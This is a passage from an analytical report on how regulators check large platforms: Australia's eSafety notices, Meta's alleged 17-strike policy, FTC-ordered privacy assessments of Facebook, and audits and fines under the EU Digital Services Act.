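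The later rounds also suggest that it matters whether a regulator asks about results. Snap warns teenagers when they receive messages from certain suspicious accounts, which would have counted as a success if the regulator had asked only a yes-or-no question. According to Snap's figures in Report 3, 99.64% of the teenagers in Australia who received a warning clicked through to the message anyway, and 0.30% chose to report or block the sender. Google added a way to report harmful content in its Messages app, but the form was long and complicated. No user worldwide used it to report child exploitation in the second half of 2025, although this may be partly because the form was new.

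The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, remained dissatisfied. The Next Web's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* quotes her in July 2026 as saying that her office had shown companies evidence of how criminals used their services and had not received adequate responses. IJM Australia, an anti-slavery group, argues in *Stronger online safety laws needed to protect children* (2025) that the findings show the need for a legal duty of care. The case for such a duty is fairly strong, since the companies were already answering the questions and some of the gaps had been public since 2022.

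### Meta's strike policy

On 21 November 2025, a court unsealed a filing in litigation against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. More than 1,800 plaintiffs, including school districts, parents and state attorneys general, accuse the companies of harming young people. IBTimes UK's *Meta 'Lied to Congress' About Risks on Kids, Refused to Enforce Protections* reports testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, about a policy she discovered after joining Meta in 2020.

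Many platforms record a strike when an account breaks a rule and suspend the account after a set number of strikes. Jayakumar testified that an account could commit 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" before Meta suspended it on the 17th. In *Meta had a 17-strike policy for sex trafficking, former safety leader claims*, a news report on the filing, she calls this a very high threshold. The plaintiffs say internal documents confirm her testimony, according to After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, a commentary critical of the company.

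Meta disputes the claim. Inside Telecom's *Meta Gave Sex-Trafficking Accounts 16 Chances, Unsealed Documents Show* reports that Meta says it has long removed accounts immediately when it suspects trafficking or exploitation. Meta also said that the plaintiffs had interpreted its documents selectively. The disagreement may be partly about categories. The filing describes the policy as covering "trafficking of humans for sex", but the quoted testimony from Jayakumar refers to prostitution and solicitation, which can involve adults selling sex without being trafficked. A high threshold for removing accounts would be much worse for trafficking than for prostitution without trafficking, though a moderator often can't tell them apart from a single post.

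A complaint from an earlier lawsuit against Meta, published by the Rhode Island Treasury (2023), alleges that the company admitted internally in 2019 that its platform enabled "all three stages of the human exploitation life cycle".

### Would either duty have revealed the policy?

The tip line almost certainly would not have revealed the policy. When Jayakumar joined Meta, companies did not have to report trafficking. If the policy had operated after 2024 and Meta had reported 16 child trafficking violations by one account, police would have received 16 reports and the yearly total would have risen by 16, but Meta would not have had to disclose that the account was still open. An analyst might have noticed the same username recurring among millions of reports. Meta would not have had to report violations that involved only adults.

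Australia's eSafety regulator could have uncovered the policy by asking directly in a notice how many violations lead to suspension. The questions about repeat offenders in its August 2025 report instead covered how companies stop banned users from opening new accounts. All eight companies said they used signals to do this, but their answers don't show how long an offender stays on a platform before being banned. In an answer about information it received from other companies, Meta said it might apply "a strike" to an offending account. Asking how many strikes lead to suspension could have revealed the threshold, if Meta still had one by then and answered accurately.

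Even so, the public might not have learned the threshold, because the Commissioner withholds details that would help offenders. If the threshold of 17 were published, offenders would know how often they could break the rules. But the Commissioner would have known the number and could have pressed Meta to lower it.

LegalReader's *Meta Faces Further Claims of Lax Safety Practices in Lawsuit* (2025) explains that the evidence came from discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers did not need to know in advance what to ask, and they could also question a former executive under oath. Neither reporting duty routinely gives officials this kind of access. But discovery needs someone willing to sue, and the public learned of the alleged policy about five years after Jayakumar came across it, through extracts chosen by Meta's opponents.

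A regulator could get some of the same benefit sooner by combining the two duties. It could draw a random sample of accounts that a platform had reported to the tip line, then ask how many earlier violations each account had and whether the account was still open 30 days after the report. This would test a claim like Meta's that it removes such accounts at once. The regulator would need legal access to sensitive police data, and in the United States compelled reports might face free-speech objections. The regulator would also need to inspect the account records itself, because a company that had been too lenient would have a reason to describe them favourably.

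## Facebook's privacy assessments under a US federal order

The lawyers suing Meta saw its internal records only because they went to court. Outside firms have examined the company's privacy programme since 2012, when it was still called Facebook, under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. This settlement and a similar one between the FTC and Google set up the first long-running outside checks on large platforms.

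In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that an app developer had sold data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

### The 2012 order

The FTC announced the settlement in November 2011 and made it final in mid-2012. Its complaint, printed with the order in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (2012), alleged eight violations. It alleged, for example, that when users chose to share information with "Friends Only," apps their friends used could also access it. It also alleged that Facebook charged developers up to $375 for a "Verified App" badge and told users these apps had passed a detailed review, but checked their security no more carefully than any other app's. Facebook denied the allegations.

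The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to obtain an outside assessment of it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and hired the assessor, but FTC staff had to approve the choice. The assessor had to list Facebook's privacy controls (its policies and procedures for reducing risks), explain why they were adequate, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was safe. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report but could keep later ones on file until the FTC asked for them.

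One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the order partly because he was not sure it covered deceptive data sharing by apps on Facebook. The majority replied that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own promises about it. Cambridge Analytica later got its data through an app.

### Assessments and audits

*Can FTC consent orders police privacy?*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, whereas an assessment of this kind certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself. Accountants don't separate the two so clearly. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Facebook and Google both chose an "attestation", which accountants count as a type of audit. In an attestation, managers make statements about their own programme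 and select the criteria, and the outside firm looks for evidence that the statements are true.

Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it. In another expert's example, an assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one.

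Facebook's managers defined their privacy programme through nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, according to letters to the FTC obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018). Complaints from EPIC, a campaign group, had helped bring about the settlement. Facebook said it had used the American accounting institute's detailed privacy principles as a benchmark, but Gray found no sign of them in the published assertions.

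### The 2017 report

PwC's third regular report, covering 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, concluded that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", as quoted by 9to5Mac. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) says PwC had tested the controls Facebook put in place to meet the order's requirements. It is hard to judge how PwC tested them. Gray notes that in an attestation a "test" can be as simple as asking employees whether a manager's statement is true.

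The app had collected the data in 2014, before the period PwC was examining, when Facebook's rules still allowed it. But Facebook learned of the sale to Cambridge Analytica in late 2015, within that period. The order required Facebook to adjust its privacy programme when it learned of anything likely to affect the programme materially, so its response to the sale was a fair subject for the assessment.

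A control can pass a test like this without preventing the harm. Suppose Facebook had required every developer to promise not to sell user data. PwC could have picked 50 developers, found a signed promise from each and passed the control, even if some of them were selling data. To discover that, it would have had to ask for a list of known violations or examine what developers did with the data.

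It is not publicly known whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica or whether PwC asked about such incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reports that the public version of PwC's report has 54 pages, more than half of them fully redacted. The SEC (2019) alleged that from January 2016 to March 2018 Facebook's financial reports told investors that misuse of user data was a hypothetical risk, and that Facebook already knew a researcher had transferred data on about 30 million users.

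In emails that EPIC also obtained, FTC staff complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. These concerns were sensible because Facebook had bought WhatsApp in 2014, but pursuing them would not have uncovered the Cambridge Analytica sale.

PwC's next report, by contrast, was critical. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes an unfinished version that the firm gave Facebook in June 2019. PwC wrote that, had it completed the work, it would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. It faulted Facebook's procedure for detecting and handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders, as well as its staff training and its vetting of new products. The same firm could therefore reach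 an unfavourable conclusion under the same order. By then, however, the scandal was public, Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and the FTC had reopened its investigation, so a second favourable report would have been much riskier for PwC than displeasing its client.

### The critics and the Commission's defence

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, criticised the assessments two years before the scandal. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* reproduces the abstract of his 2016 article, which argues that the largest companies are too rich for ordinary fines to matter. Agencies therefore depend on monitoring, which Hoofnagle thought they also struggled to do. Gray cites him asking how Google's 2012 assessment, only 22 pages long in its redacted form, could cover the data practices of all Google's products.

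Gray mainly objected that the FTC's privacy cases usually arose from problems a company had overlooked or explained badly to users, which a check that starts from managers' own statements will rarely find. The assessments did not appear to trace where personal data went inside or outside the company, or to discuss violations that came to light during the period. Gray also mentions Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee who said he had urged senior executives in 2011 and 2012 to use their contractual right to audit developers. PwC might have learned something useful by interviewing people like him.

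A favourable assessment could even protect the company. When the FTC accused the identity-protection firm LifeLock of poor data security in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because an outside assessor had approved the firm's security. If her view had prevailed, companies would have had more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

The FTC had strongly defended the assessments at the start. It told one commenter in 2012 that they would be an effective way to monitor compliance, and it called them "biennial privacy audits" in a letter to EPIC. David Vladeck, then the agency's head of consumer protection, said auditors would make sure that companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Gray's account of the reports suggests that PwC did much less than this.

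A better defence is that the FTC did not have to rely on the assessor. The order required Facebook to keep any document that called its compliance into question for five years, and the FTC could demand to see it. Staff could have used this power at any time to ask about data misuse by developers. Ireland's data protection authority examined Facebook directly in 2011 and 2012 and, by Gray's account, required 45 specific changes. The FTC wanted outside assessors partly because it was a small agency with many companies to watch.

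The order also made large penalties possible. The FTC can rarely obtain money for a first privacy violation that caused users no financial loss, but it can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an existing order.

### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the 2012 order. The alleged violations included failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, although PwC had certified the programme in 2017. The penalty was by far the largest the FTC had obtained in a privacy case, but it equalled about four weeks of Facebook's revenue at the time.

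The settlement came with a stricter order, which FTC (2019) describes and which took effect in April 2020.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's power over the assessor | Approval | Approval and removal |
| Evidence | Any procedures generally accepted in the profession | The assessor's own fact-finding, sampling and testing |
| Managers' assertions | Could be the basis of the assessment | Cannot be the main basis |
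| Oversight by directors | None specified | A privacy committee of independent directors, to which the assessor reports directly |
| Personal responsibility | None specified | Regular certifications by Zuckerberg and the compliance officers |

The order also prohibits Facebook from misleading the assessor, so withholding an incident like the Cambridge Analytica sale would now be riskier. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. They must do the same each year for the company as a whole. A false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. Only the board committee can remove the compliance officers.

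These changes answered much of Gray's criticism, but Facebook still hired the assessor. Gray had proposed that the FTC hire and direct the assessor at the company's expense. The order also lacked the random assignment and routine re-checks used in the Gujarat experiment. However, the FTC can remove an assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to fear the regulator as well as the client.

Both Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too weak, and critics told The Hill that it would create a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model.

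### The new assessor's findings

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order. It covered the six months from 25 October 2020 and was 230 pages long. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* quotes the assessment's conclusion that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas.

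Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) emphasises a different part of the report. It quotes the assessor as calling the programme "appropriately comprehensive" and argues that a new programme of this size was bound to need improvement. The two quotations are compatible, since a programme can cover the right subjects and still work badly. Protiviti's report was much more critical than PwC's in 2017, probably in part because of the new rules. The change of firm and the attention that followed the scandal may also have contributed.

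Facebook and the FTC redacted the gaps and weaknesses before releasing the report, so the public still could not see what was wrong. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found that they had even removed the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed. Those two numbers seem unlikely to help attackers, though some other details could.

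Facebook also cited the order to justify cutting off outside researchers from New York University in August 2021. They were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook said it was protecting privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The FTC objected to this use of its order.

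Facebook itself, rather than the assessor, found one serious fault. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had promised to stop sending a user's private data to an app that the user had not opened for 90 days. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* explains that when one person used an app, the app could still request data about a friend who had stopped using it. A Facebook engineer noticed the error in June 2020, and the company notified the FTC 13 days later. An assessor might have found it much earlier by testing the promise with a few accounts, but only if they had thought to test requests made through a friend.

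### The dispute since 2023

On 3 May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show why the agency should not impose stricter terms. The FTC relied partly on Protiviti's findings, which were nearly two years old by then. *Round Three* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, quotes the allegation that the gaps and weaknesses together presented "substantial risks to the public". Meta replied that it had fixed the coding errors quickly and expected the assessor's second report to show substantial progress.

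The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and to stop it from launching new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. The launch restriction would give the assessor's findings immediate consequences, which the earlier orders had not done. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors’ Data* (2023), a legal critique, objects that it would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The concern is fair, especially because an assessor able to halt a product worth billions would come under enormous pressure from Meta, which hired it.

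Meta disputes both the facts and the FTC's power to change its settlement with the company. In the 847-page public version of its 2024 response, Meta claims in headings that it "More Than Satisfied" the order's requirements, but much of the text beneath them is redacted. The Record reports that a federal judge, Randolph Moss, refused to halt the FTC's case and that Meta appealed. In January 2025 the FTC rejected several of Meta's arguments about the agency's power to modify the order.

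The case was still unresolved in April 2026. In *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*, Yuan and Swift (2026) reported that the US government, after a setback in an appeals court, was opposing a new attempt by Meta to stop the case. Nearly five years after Protiviti reported the gaps, the FTC had still not imposed the proposed restrictions.

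## Audits of the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of every very large online platform and search engine, whether or not anyone suspects it of breaking the law. The FTC's orders, by contrast, bind one company at a time, after the agency has accused it of breaking the law. Three rounds of audit reports have appeared under the Act since late 2024. In roughly the same period, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these services, has fined three of them. The auditors found many minor faults, but they often gave no opinion on the matters the Commission was investigating, and there is little sign that their work led to any of the fines.

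Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half of the companies whose services the Commission has designated as very large are not American. They include the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress, Temu and Shein. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot covered by the Act, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, puts the total at 28 services and says the three new ones must comply by January 2027. Services designated in 2024 faced their first audit in 2025, so the three new ones should have their first audits in 2027 or later.

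### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with the company's own assessment of its systemic risks, which Article 34 requires at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children, and the company must consider how its ranking, moderation, advertising and use of data affect each one. The platform in the invented example would have to examine whether wrongful suspensions fall more heavily on speakers of the minority language. The company must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

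Under Article 37, the company then chooses and pays the auditor and must give it access to all relevant data. The auditor checks the two risk duties and many others, such as writing clear terms and handling complaints, and reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each. To safeguard independence, the Act requires that the auditor has not sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, does not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, and does not accept a fee that depends on the result. Gujarat's pollution auditors were filing false readings under comparable rules on qualifications and rotation.

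The Commission set out the audit method in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Auditors must state their criteria, describe their tests and reach a "reasonable level of assurance". Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues explain in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) that tests can include measurements and experiments on algorithms, and that auditors must justify the size and method of their samples. But the regulation requires such tests only when the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other checks.

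A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to write an implementation report. It must either adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential details from the public versions, but the Commission receives the full ones.

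Researchers, whom the platforms don't choose or pay, provide a check separate from the audits. Article 40 lets them use data that is already public on a platform, and those approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also end an investigation by accepting binding commitments.

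### The first audits, in 2024

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all of them and found that three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had done 17. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that all of them contained critical remarks and that nine contained several disclaimers of opinion. KPMG's counts are more useful than its judgements, because it sells these audits itself.

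Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* is the most detailed criticism of these reports. Holznagel read most of them and used EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples. For Facebook, EY copied the wording of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's definition of a term where Meta had one. EY never explained what it thought a provision required, or told Meta that a definition was too generous. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

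Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (tracking users to predict what they like). Facebook offered one, but it did not keep the setting when users chose it, and campaign groups thought this broke the law. EY did not mention the problem. It had set no criterion for how effective the choice had to be, so it could confirm only that the option existed.

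Judging by the public reports, EY's testing was also thin. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and saw that a confirmation followed. Testers could have sent Facebook hundreds of notices and recorded what happened, as testers did under an earlier German law on social networks. Auditors also mostly limited their review of risk assessments to checking that a company had a procedure for scoring risks and had followed it. They seldom asked whether the company had found the right risks.

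Ranking systems got the least scrutiny. In its YouTube report, EY wrote that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. Holznagel called this a white flag, since the Act requires auditors to have the technical skill to examine algorithms and guarantees them the data to do so.

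### Why auditors gave no opinion

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission was investigating all of these matters. KPMG similarly reached no conclusion on some provisions for TikTok. In the first round of audits, Albert counted four services whose auditors disclaimed an opinion on the risk duties: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

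EY's reason was that the Commission might hold significant evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large firms, had recommended this approach in a position paper. KPMG defended it in its review, arguing that an investigation creates circumstances outside the platform's control that keep auditors from getting everything they need to judge the risks. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability, because a positive opinion could look negligent if the Commission later found a breach.

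Auditors had some reasonable grounds for withholding an opinion. The law sets no benchmark for an adequate risk assessment, nobody had done this kind of audit before, and signing a favourable opinion without enough evidence is worse than giving none. But an investigation doesn't reduce an auditor's access to data, and EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits. Under the Delegated Regulation, outside warnings can also give rise to "reasonable doubts", which should lead to more testing. Holznagel argues that the opening of an investigation is one such warning. He found nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip auditing a duty because the Commission is investigating it.

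The auditors justified not examining algorithms by writing that these systems may not work consistently and may reproduce their programmers' biases, but those risks are a stronger reason to examine them.

### The same duty, audited four ways

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors in the 2024 round checked YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok against the same rules on recommendations, children and advertising.

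The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. In auditing Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted Meta's definition of reasonable certainty, which relied on the age the user had given. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 would therefore count as an adult. EY reported that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but EY gave no figure and did not explain how it had checked.

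The platforms also have to let users change how the service recommends content to them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings worked. KPMG reached a negative conclusion about TikTok's settings, writing that it could not establish whether they had worked throughout the year because it lacked evidence on all the changes made to the system in that time. KPMG may well have been the more careful auditor, even though TikTok got the worse result. Solarova and colleagues noticed this pattern more widely. Auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while those who made unsupported claims gave positive ones. The researchers studied only four reports and saw only the public versions, so EY may have done more than it described.

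One proposal is for auditors to create simulated users, have them behave in set ways and record what the platform shows them. An earlier experiment of this kind tested TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who read only the company's documents would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

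### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 services that had published a second-round audit by December 2025. Temu and the pornography site XNXX should have been in this round but had published nothing.

| Share of conclusions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
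| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages appear to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Nineteen of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion, since failing even a few duties was usually enough. The pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. EY again gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram. These overall results are of little use for comparing platforms. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025, probably because of how its auditors worked more than any sharp decline in its compliance.

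The fall from 11% to 6%, which KPMG describes as steady improvement, doesn't show how much the platforms' conduct improved. Companies had another year to prepare, and many of the first-year faults were missing records and untested procedures, which are fairly easy to fix. The mix of services had also changed, and X had replaced its unusually critical auditor.

The most common failure in 2025 was under Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content, without undue delay, what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on this requirement. They gave no service a negative conclusion on recommendation systems, although KPMG noted that platforms still did not explain well enough how much weight each factor has.

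Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, before some services had published their 2026 documents. The clearest result so far is that FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument.

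FTI's task was easier than it would have been in 2024, because the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Most companies now measure themselves against these guidelines, and auditors can use them too instead of inventing a standard. But Pornhub's second failure shows that a company can receive a clear negative finding, give its reasons and carry on, because only the Commission can make it stop.

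### How X replaced its auditor

The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in December 2023, partly over its systemic risk duties. FTI Consulting, then X's auditor, still gave an opinion on those duties in its 2024 report, which at 350 pages was the longest of the round. FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties for any service.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and data practices affected risks. X said it had assessed its data practices separately but did not give FTI that assessment. FTI also questioned a policy that X calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. X had presented the policy only as a way to reduce harm. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving more of these posts online might increase harm.

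X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Albert accepts that the Commission might interpret the duties differently but considers this a weak excuse for ignoring the findings altogether. Several findings, such as the missing assessment, hardly depended on fine points of interpretation.

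X then hired a new auditor, BDO, for the 2025 round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and followed its guidance, so it gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, every conclusion BDO did reach was positive or positive with comments. BDO still gave a negative opinion overall because so much was under investigation. Anyone who looked only at the individual conclusions would have seen no failures, even though FTI had found many a year earlier.

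The Act does not require companies to keep the same auditor, and some other EU rules require them to change regularly, so replacing FTI was not improper in itself. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. The approach of X's new auditor, BDO, was also predictable from guidance published by its industry body. X had treated the investigation as a reason not to act on its previous auditor's findings, and BDO then treated it as a reason not to make any. Albert points out that this could go on for years if auditors stay silent until every appeal has ended.

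On 5 December 2025, about a week after the second round of reports appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) lists the grounds as misleading "verified account" signals and shortcomings in both X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The fine did not cover the risk duties on which FTI had criticised X, and those duties remained under investigation.

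### AliExpress, its auditor and the Commission

AliExpress offers the best comparison between an auditor and the regulator, because both examined the same duties. The Commission opened its investigation on 14 March 2024. KPMG audited AliExpress that year and disclaimed an opinion on its risk assessment and mitigation. KPMG recommended, among other things, a clearer internal policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but it did not tell AliExpress that any particular feature should have had one.

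On 20 July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty so far under the Act. The Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that AliExpress failed in several ways to assess the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, and did not take effective measures to reduce it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) explains that the Commission looked at AliExpress's staffing levels, how well its detection systems worked, how it dealt with bad sellers, and whether its recommendations and advertising added to the risk. A competent auditor could have asked about all of these. The firm advises platforms that they now need "robust evidence and meaningful metrics", a harder test than most auditors had applied.

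AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and reportedly plans to appeal. It told Jahangir (2026) that it invests heavily in risk assessment and product safety (*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The company must submit a plan to correct the failures. According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a board of national regulators has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide.

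A negative opinion published in late 2024, about 20 months before the fine, might have warned shoppers and put some pressure on the company. But KPMG issued a disclaimer, so it at least did not vouch for AliExpress. If KPMG had checked only that the company had a documented procedure, as auditors did for many other services, it might have given a positive opinion on the assessment that the Commission later condemned. AliExpress could then have used that opinion in its defence, much as one American commissioner thought a favourable assessment should protect LifeLock.

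### Did the audits contribute to the fines?

| Service | Auditor's opinion on the risk duties | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| X | Partly negative (2024), withheld where the Commission was investigating (2025) | €120 million fine on other duties, December 2025 |
| Temu | No audit published by December 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Disclaimer (2024) | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
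| Facebook and Instagram | Disclaimer (2024) | Preliminary finding on scam advertisements, December 2026 |

Audits probably did not prompt the Commission's investigations of X, AliExpress and Meta, which began before the first audit reports came out in late 2024. In its second review, KPMG instead traces the 15 investigations the Commission had opened by then to 58 requests for information, the EU's version of a transparency notice. The Commission asked about risk assessment more than any other subject.

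Temu was fined without a published audit. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission had accused it of not doing enough against illegal products.

Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that Temu drew up an action plan after the fine and that the EU backed it in October 2026. The Commission could evidently build a case and get a response without a public audit.

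The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives more detail about the evidence in its case over scam advertisements, listing public evidence from outside sources, Meta's answers to requests for information, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It does not mention audits, although the public evidence could include them. After the AliExpress fine, the Dutch regulator ACM likewise stressed the value of users' complaints, some of which had come through its own office.

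Meta's duty to report on the same risks every year gave the Commission a record it could use against the company. The Commission noted that the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly reports on Facebook and Instagram, and took this as a sign that the company had not learned from experience. EY could also have compared one year with the next, but in 2024 it gave no opinion on these duties.

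Albert describes the audits as part of the background to enforcement, since the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings. Commission staff may read the unredacted reports and use them to choose their questions, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

### What the audits did reveal

The auditors tended to print companies' own definitions, which was useful because some had not been public. Holznagel found that Facebook counts a decision on a user's complaint as timely if it takes no more than 72 hours. He also found that Facebook's threshold for acting against people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content is seven violations in a year, and that the first penalty is a 24-hour block within a geographical area. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

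Lawyers in the American litigation against Meta needed discovery to obtain evidence of an alleged 17-strike policy. Facebook's seven-violation threshold, which covers a different rule, is the same type of fact, but it was published in a routine audit. Critics can now argue about whether seven is too many. Under the same article, a regulator could ask how many accounts reach six violations and then continue.

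KPMG's audits also found ordinary failures, including late responses to notices, missing records, contact forms that users struggled to find, and terms that were not available in every EU language. Companies fixed some of these during the year. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers improvements to how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Those are two of the areas where EY had given no conclusion on Facebook, so the progress there came from the Commission's investigation rather than the audit.

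### Moderation figures that do not match

Platforms must also send a short record of each moderation decision to a public EU database and publish reports with totals. Since July 2025, the reports have had to follow a common template. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the reports of eight social media platforms with their 630 million database records for the second half of 2025.

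The totals should at least roughly agree. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
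| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

X reported 20.9 million such actions and recorded none in the database. It submitted almost no records for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its records arrived more than a month after the decision. Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database records and one of the highest for its report, and they suspect that separate teams produce the two. The scores are the researchers' judgement, unlike the mismatched totals. Different counting rules could explain some of the gaps, but probably not one as large as YouTube's.

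YouTube's automated moderation looks very different depending on the measure used. YouTube reported that its systems for user content were 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning that they caught 0.15% of the content that broke the rules. Both figures can be correct, because most content breaks no rules, so a system that flags almost nothing is right nearly all the time. The recall figure may instead be a mistake. An auditor with access to YouTube's records could find out which explanation is right, while outside researchers can only point out the problem.

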